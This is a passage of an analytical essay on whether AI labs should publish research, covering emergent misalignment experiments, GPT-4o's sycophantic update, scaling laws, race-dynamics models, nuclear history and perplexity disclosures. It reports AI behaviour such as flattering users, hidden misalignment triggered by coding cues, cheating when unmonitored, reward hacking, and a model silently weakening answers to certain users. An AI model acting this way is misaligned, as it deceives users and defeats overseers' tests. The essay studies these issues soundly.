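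To explain the effect, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and tested the ones that had grown most. The one they called the "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples also removed its misalignment. Outsiders could not have done the analysis on GPT-4o because it required the model's weights and a sample of its pretraining data.

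Because OpenAI published its explanation, outsiders could test it on models they had. Nadaf looked for a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it would be a poor remedy in practice. Another group reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that strengthening single features in four open-weight models could produce misalignment. The group traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona explanation therefore seems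 incomplete, because the form of the training examples matters as well as their content.

Outsiders also found limits to the original result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six of its tests, with deception up 23.1 percentage points. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect consistently, and both were very large, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model reversed the pattern, giving misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A group that could afford only small models might have concluded that Betley's team was mistaken.

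Other researchers tested remedies, including the obvious precaution of diluting bad training data with harmless examples. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on such a mixture looked aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding. They did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A lab that relied on the standard tests would have believed that the precaution worked.

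These exchanges are good evidence that publishing findings corrects mistakes, but Betley's team could do its work without OpenAI's training methods because any customer could get permission to fine-tune the model.

The findings also had to reach people who could act on them. OpenAI responded publicly to this one, but labs have no obligation to. The Allen Institute for AI complained in *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) that when outsiders report weaknesses in closed models, companies' use of the reports is "undocumented and unofficial". An outsider can't easily tell whether a lab has fixed the underlying fault or only blocked the prompts in the report.

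### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two months after Betley's paper, OpenAI made a mistake that its users noticed within days. An update completed on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the good results. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the episode as a controversy over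 the model's tone.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It had also made several other changes that each looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Outside experts might have spotted the mistake, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. It quotes Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who says AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". If OpenAI had announced the new reward beforehand, a reader could have predicted flattery and asked whether anyone had tested for it. Outsiders could also hold OpenAI to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should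 behave, which discourages sycophancy.

But that reader would have needed to act quickly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it hadn't proactively announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. The fault came from a combination of changes, so it would have been hard to foresee from a description of each one. Users found it anyway, without knowing anything about the reward, because flattery is easy to see. They would be much less likely to catch a model that behaved well in conversation and cheated only when there were no signs of monitoring.

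Publication did more good afterwards. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to the reports engineers write after a system fails (Willison, 2025). Other developers could learn from OpenAI's longer account which reward had caused trouble and which test was missing. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy to the checks it runs before a launch.

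### Correcting a scaling law

Outside checking corrects errors about capability too. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it two years later. Both teams studied the loss L, another name for a model's log-perplexity. The Chinchilla team described it as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

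where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the error that no amount of computing removes. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their experiments. Training takes roughly C = 6ND calculations, so a lab with a fixed budget has to trade N against D. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). Since α and β are roughly equal, the exponent is close to one half.

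Under Kaplan's rule, model size grows as computing power raised to the power 0.88. A lab with 100 times more computing power would therefore build a model about 58 times larger and train it on only 1.7 times more text. The Chinchilla rule would make both about ten times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of the error by taking the loss that a lab would reach under Kaplan's rule and calculating how much computing power it would need to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. If it needs half as much, the correction helps the lab as much as doubling its computing power would.

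Because both teams had described their methods, others could work out why they disagreed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), researchers got close to Kaplan's exponent by copying the original batch size and learning-rate schedule, which control how training adjusts the weights, and by leaving the model's last layer out of the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to how the teams added up computing power, since Kaplan's team left out part of the model that the Chinchilla team counted. According to *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla rule itself gives the wrong ratio of text to parameters, and is off by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's largest training runs.

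In this case, publication worked almost as its defenders describe. One lab made a precise claim, another tested it, and the result reached everyone who could use it, so every developer could get a more capable model for the same money.

### How many people would look?

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the project, worries that too few people will examine the most important systems. He guesses that labs already wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. He expects that fear of a public backlash and government intervention will make them wait longer to announce AGI, which he defines as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. During that time, only "a few dozen people" would judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small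 group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

He compares this with the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that the test was safe. He thinks an AGI project would face equally serious questions, with fewer calculations and more speculation. In his view, openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to study the models and criticise the lab's arguments for their safety.

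Kokotajlo once thought openness would make things worse by intensifying the race between developers, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants labs to publish their best internal test results and the full argument for why their systems are safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the labs use internally. He does not want labs to release their weights, and he doesn't ask them to publish training recipes.

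His "few dozen" is a forecast, and METR's investigations inside labs already add some outsiders to that number. But the concern is reasonable, because a small team that depends on one company's success is likely to have mistaken beliefs that it is reluctant to give up. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a broader version of the argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He points to medicine, aviation and engineering, where people made progress by openly challenging assumptions and finding mistakes. He also describes a policy that Anthropic reversed after researchers criticised it. Under that policy, Anthropic's model could silently give weaker answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems.

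Openness helps only if enough qualified people check the published work. The AES competition is about the best case, with a small and expert field, a deadline and a government agency collecting the results. But the first round produced only 28 papers and 56 sets of public comments on 15 ciphers, or fewer than two papers per cipher, and some ciphers received no comments on their security. Multiplying Kokotajlo's few dozen people by 10 gives a few hundred, which is more than attended the first AES conference. Multiplying by 1,000 gives tens of thousands, which is probably more than have both the skills and the interest. AI has no equivalent of NIST to assign a checker to each important claim. Some of the checking is done by people like Nadaf, who worked independently and tested a single model.

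Computing power also limits what outsiders can check. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says that universities can barely get access to the most advanced systems. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with very large computing resources, but concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest labs. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is cheap, which is why so many groups could study emergent misalignment, though the size of the models still affected the results. An error in the pretraining of a frontier model is much harder to check, because outsiders would have to repeat the run or something close to it.

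Kokotajlo's proposal partly avoids this problem, since the lab would run the expensive model and outsiders would only question it. Publishing the recipe does not, because the organisations best able to test a recipe for a frontier training run are the other frontier labs, as when DeepMind tested OpenAI's scaling law. Those labs also have the most to gain from using the recipe.

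## Does secrecy make rivals race harder?

Competitors read a lab's papers too. If the lab doesn't publish, they may assume it is far ahead and drop safety work to keep up. If they do react this way, publishing would make every lab calmer and more careful.

The argument that secrecy makes rivals race harder depends on three conditions, any of which could fail. Labs have to succeed in hiding their progress, rivals have to overestimate that progress, and the overestimates have to make rivals less careful than the truth would. If a lab would cut corners just as readily after learning where its competitors really stood, openness would not help.

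*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from games in which people act out an AI race. According to the paper, AI research has become much more secretive, and anyone relying on public information probably has a flawed picture of it. But players in these games very often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets. If real governments do the same, secrecy hides less from a determined state than from the public and law-abiding competitors.

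Racing may also cause secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this is likely, and that the secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. Labs became more secretive as competition between them grew, so the timing alone can't show which caused which. Game theorists have tried to separate the two effects by working out how rivals should behave when they know more or less about each other.

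### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

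A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

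The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities takes only a few lines. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard gets s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

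s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. This matches the formula in the paper. Two random capabilities between 0 and μ are μ/3 apart on average, so if μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(3e). The paper's general formula gives the same result for two teams.

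If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. These numbers are useful for comparing situations, not for forecasting. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead halves to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1. But if publishing also makes the teams trust each other more and enmity drops to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.25. The laggard then stays behind, because it gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 by doing so and just under 0.15 by overtaking.

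In this model, publishing makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The lead is likely to shrink because, as Bostrom pointed out, only computing power and data separate developers who all have the same algorithms. The effect on enmity is harder to predict. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to lower it, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, but they don't estimate how much any of these would help.

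### Would sharing reduce enmity?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which enmity has two sources. Rivals may be hostile to each other, or the prize may be so large that losing it would hurt even a friendly competitor. Publishing research might ease hostility, since scientists who read and build on each other's work have some reason for goodwill, but it does much less to reduce the size of the prize. A lab that has read its rival's paper on reinforcement learning still loses most of the market, or most of its influence over how the world uses AI, if the rival gets to advanced AI first.

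A commitment to share the finished technology would directly reduce the advantage of winning. Suppose a lab values a rival's success at 0.2, so its enmity is 0.8. If the rival credibly promised access to the finished system, and this raised the lab's value for the rival's success to 0.7, enmity would fall to 0.3. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level would rise from about 0.13 to 0.33. But the promise has to be believable, and a lab would have to keep it just when it would gain the most from breaking it.

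Bostrom's discussion of the economics of openness suggests another way sharing could weaken the motive to race. Companies invest in research partly because they expect to profit from ideas that others don't have. A law or norm that pushed all developers to share would reduce that profit, and might lead them to invest less and move more slowly. He thought the overall effect on speed was unclear, because sharing also saves researchers from duplicating each other's work. The incentive changes only if the rule covers everyone, because a lab that publishes on its own gives its rivals ideas while they can still expect to profit from their own secrets.

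### When rivals can see each other

Publishing a method reduces a lab's lead over its rivals and also shows them how far the lab has got. The argument about suspicion depends on the second effect, which Armstrong and colleagues examined by varying what the teams know.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they expect to be behind. With two teams, a team with capability c and enmity e chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e). Learning a rival's capability makes a leader more cautious if it is far ahead and less cautious if it is only just ahead. For example, a leader with a capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.67 if it can't see its rival. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.2, it chooses complete safety. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.9, its safety level falls to 0.2.

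The overall effect depends on how often the teams are close in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. When the range of capability is wide, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

| Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
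|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, so Armstrong and colleagues called their result a "curse of too much information". They thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Frontier labs now know much more about their own prospects. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Labs can't easily give up this knowledge, so the remaining choice is between the last two columns. Seeing rivals' progress makes the race safer when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, and more dangerous when skill matters a lot.

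The table probably makes publication look safer than it is, because it leaves out the new competitors that published methods would bring in. With enmity and μ both at 0.5 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. On the other hand, the model leaves out panic. Its teams know the range of possible capabilities and calculate the odds correctly, whereas the argument about secrecy is that frightened rivals get the odds wrong. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which would make it harder for teams to agree to be careful.

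### When a small lead decides the race

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues made winning partly a matter of luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two competitors' scores, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% of the time if m is 6, and almost always if m is 60. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

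Openness looks better when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk is lower when competitors know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in highly decisive races, where a slightly higher score settles the outcome. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness becomes riskier than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 6. When a slightly higher score barely improves the odds of winning, competitors who discover that they are level have little reason to cut safety, and those who discover that they are far apart still compete less hard. In highly decisive races, level competitors cut safety sharply.

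On this account, decisiveness is likely to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. Openness about capabilities would therefore help in the early years and become dangerous later. It is hard to say where AI stands. Labs can predict fairly well how more computing power will improve pretraining, which suggests a decisive race. But several labs have stayed close to one another for years, and none has yet won outright.

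Other work suggests that whether a bigger lead is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In that case, publishing methods would be a mistake, since it helps the laggard catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Perhaps a laggard desperate not to lose is more tempted to take risks as it falls further behind.

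The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a lab in second place runs powerful systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, competitors took fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. The safety level falls by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 1, and no competitor knows its own or anyone else's capabilities.

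*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which proposes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that a developer who sees a rival's test results may learn that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper suggests reporting only whether a model passes a high threshold, so that competitors learn less about the model's exact abilities.

### Fission research before and during the war

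In 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that nuclear fission might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on it, to avoid helping Nazi Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting that a splitting uranium nucleus releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Within weeks, German physicists told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

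Szilard's failure shows that progress stays hidden only if everyone who could reveal it agrees to keep quiet. Here, openness spread alarm as well as the method. Emery-Xu and colleagues link the early publishing to low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether keeping a result secret would matter. American scientists began hiding their work around 1940, as a bomb started to look achievable.

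Secrecy can lead a rival to assume the worst. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter may have made little difference.

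Flyorov's inference doesn't show that publishing would have been better. If the Americans had kept publishing, the Soviet Union would have learned that a bomb was possible and also how to build one. Espionage alone probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A frontier lab's silence also reveals less today than the American physicists' silence did in 1942. Nearly all frontier labs have stopped publishing their main methods, and they sell the resulting models, so a competitor learns little from a missing paper that it couldn't learn from the product.

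The American atomic bomb project is the best evidence that not knowing about a rival makes people race. The US government didn't know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Better information might have stopped some people from starting, but the project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

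Niels Bohr thought openness could prevent a nuclear arms race. In June 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would have free access to information about one another. He believed this would build the confidence they needed to control nuclear weapons. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and no great power took up the proposal, so his idea was never tried.

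### The missile gap

The race to build intercontinental missiles fits the argument about suspicion better. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built them quickly. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

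Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. The case includes hidden progress, exaggerated fear and a rushed response. But the rush continued after the fear had gone, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. Either the correction came too late to slow the programme, or even an earlier one would not have slowed it.

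Khrushchev's public boast also shows that outsiders can't rely on a claim about progress unless they can check it. The boast was false, but Soviet secrecy kept them from finding out. A lab that announces great progress while hiding the evidence could frighten its competitors in the same way.

A public demonstration of a real capability can also set off a race. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built several nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far its programme had got.

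Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, in which public information is dangerous when competitors are close and helpful when they are far apart. They chose the cases themselves, and each has other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, may have lacked the means to respond whatever they knew. Still, Sputnik is hard to reconcile with the view that showing a rival the truth will calm it.

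The group's example of helpful openness is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil could have built weapons but chose not to join a race they were unlikely to win. *The IAEA Solution* models this idea as a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes reduce risk even if no one enforces it. But the leader can offer it only if it hasn't already published those discoveries, because open publication gives them to every rival, including those that promise nothing in return.

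### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Labs usually treat these figures as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

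GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 (lower is better). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the models in which OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics scored below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model started to produce results on open problems in mathematics that Pachocki called groundbreaking. He expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%.

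Pachocki proposed that labs agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. PYMNTS noted that he set no first limit or date. Reuters pointed out that the proposal doesn't say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

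OpenAI disclosed its progress but not its methods, so competitors can't tell from the figures what it changed in its architecture, data or training. Pachocki attributed a sharp improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, but didn't describe the research. So this example can't show what happens when labs publish their methods. If anything, it suggests that a lab can tell its rivals how far it has got without helping them catch up, which would weaken the argument for publishing methods to reduce suspicion.

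Microsoft replied within a day. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Suleyman called this a special case. Neither Anthropic nor Google had followed when Mowshowitz called on both to do so. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December.

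Comparing most other labs is much harder. OpenAI measured its models on a private collection of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other splits it into 1,700, its loss per token is 0.76, which looks like several years of progress. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warned of this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suleyman suggested dividing the total loss by the size of the text in bytes, which would remove this distortion, though labs would still need a shared test.

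*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figures use its own data and units, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. This limits how much the two labs learned about each other. OpenAI can see whether Anthropic is speeding up, but not whether it is ahead.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as a basis for limits. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904 and o3 scored 0.902, yet they rated 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity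 score of 0.876 but rated only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach models to cheat. He preferred to combine several safeguards, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a delay before a lab uses a new model internally to build its successor, and outside evaluators who work inside the lab. Earlier in the year, researchers at Google DeepMind had also presented evidence that perplexity "should not be blindly trusted" for choosing between models (Veličković, 2026).

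Two competitors responded to a disclosure with disclosures of their own, which is the more useful finding for the argument about secrecy. Trust between labs may grow this way, and an agreement to limit training would need some shared measure whatever the race models imply about information. Those models leave out binding agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, information can let competitors adjust to each other's behaviour and leave everyone better off. But the labs report the figures themselves, and apart from Microsoft's, nobody has compared them on a common test. A lab could misreport its score, as Khrushchev did, though to avoid a limit it would report a worse score rather than a better one.

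It is too early to see any effect on safety. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on superintelligence a few hours later. Amodei said Anthropic needed time to strengthen its safeguards. He did not credit OpenAI's disclosure, and he had been calling for a slower pace since September.

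### Would rivals race as hard anyway?

Kokotajlo no longer expects announcements to make rivals race harder, because he thinks they will go about as fast as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American labs are doing even without announcements, and points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

One reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so the disclosures Kokotajlo wants, such as internal test results, could tell competitors a lot they don't know. Even without the method, a good result shows competitors which line of research is worth pursuing and helps them raise money for it. Another reader thought that insiders and investors mostly know what is happening already, and that the important question is whether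 companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind.

If rivals are already going as fast as they can, as Kokotajlo now believes, an announcement can't speed them up, and neither can secrecy. This removes both an objection to openness and a reason for it, so his case for openness depends on outsiders finding mistakes, not on calming the race. But labs may not be going as fast as they can. Anthropic's delay, if it lasts, would show that a leading lab is willing to slow down while its competitors are close, and a lab that can choose to slow down could also be frightened into speeding up.

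## Does withholding methods favour less careful developers?

A lab that stops publishing can't make its rivals stop too. If the most careful labs withhold their methods while the least careful carry on as before, secrecy may help the less careful ones. This argument usually takes one of three forms, and the evidence differs for each.

Some worry that if only careful labs stop publishing their methods, careless ones will choose the methods that everyone else builds on and attract researchers who want to publish. Others argue that rivals learn a lab's secrets anyway, from staff who change jobs, from spies, or by working out the method themselves, so secrecy mostly keeps out honest outsiders such as academics. A third argument is that a careless developer might copy a method that makes models safer at little cost, but only if somebody publishes it, since such a developer won't spend much on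 inventing one.

All of these arguments assume that some labs are more careful than others, and it helps to know which.

### Which labs are careful?

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

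The top three are fairly stable, having come in the same order with almost the same scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The lower ranks are much less reliable. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Between the two editions, the institute also added indicators on military use and major incidents, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI stopped returning the survey. Any of these could have changed the order.

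The grades are a weaker measure of safety culture, meaning whether employees speak up about a risk and whether managers listen when a launch is at stake. The Future of Life Institute warns that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Its closest indicator is whether staff feel safe reporting concerns, which reviewers judge from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. The institute also can't verify what companies report, and finds it hard to tell poor practices from poor disclosure, so a careful company that said little about itself would get a bad grade.

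Anthropic leads the index while publishing very little about how it builds its models. It got a B+ for information sharing, the best grade in that area, because the indicators cover things like system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), incident reports and lobbying rather than training methods. Advocates of publication worry about this combination of relative care and secrecy about methods.

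"Careful" is also a relative term. No company got better than a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds.

### Who sets the pace, and who gets the researchers?

In 2017 Bostrom noted that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputation with peers and future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. Labs that wanted the best people therefore had a selfish reason to let them publish.

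The leading labs have since become secretive, and they still recruit well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. It also says the labs with the most computing power probably have the best researchers. DeepSeek differs from the American labs in many ways besides publishing, so the comparison can't show how many researchers secrecy puts off. But if researchers chose labs mainly for the chance to publish, OpenAI and Anthropic should be struggling to hire.

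Computing power also limits how far a careless lab can set the pace. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's essay credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and argues that labs with a tenth of the computing power probably can't invent new methods faster.

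Publishing gives a smaller lab influence over what outsiders study. Most of the outside experiments on reward hacking, for example, used DeepSeek's GRPO or its descendant DAPO. If careful labs publish nothing about training, outside safety researchers will work mainly on the methods of labs with worse safety grades.

Anthropic's early history shows how little one lab's restraint can do. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Wasil and colleagues write that the launch appears to have increased both the pace of AI development and the hype around it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art was smaller. Its restraint may have delayed the rush by a few months. Anthropic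 was withholding a product rather than a method. OpenAI is one of the more careful labs by the index's grades, so a lab doesn't need to be especially careless to set the pace when another holds back.

### How long do secrets last?

According to Epoch AI's essay, methods can spread without a paper when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct them from public information. Proof that something is possible also encourages others to try to copy it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Espionage is harder to date because successful thefts usually stay secret.

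The best-known case in language models is DeepSeek's R1, which came about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI found a similar lag across models more broadly. It estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model then available and measured the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the world's best model, the average rose to six months.

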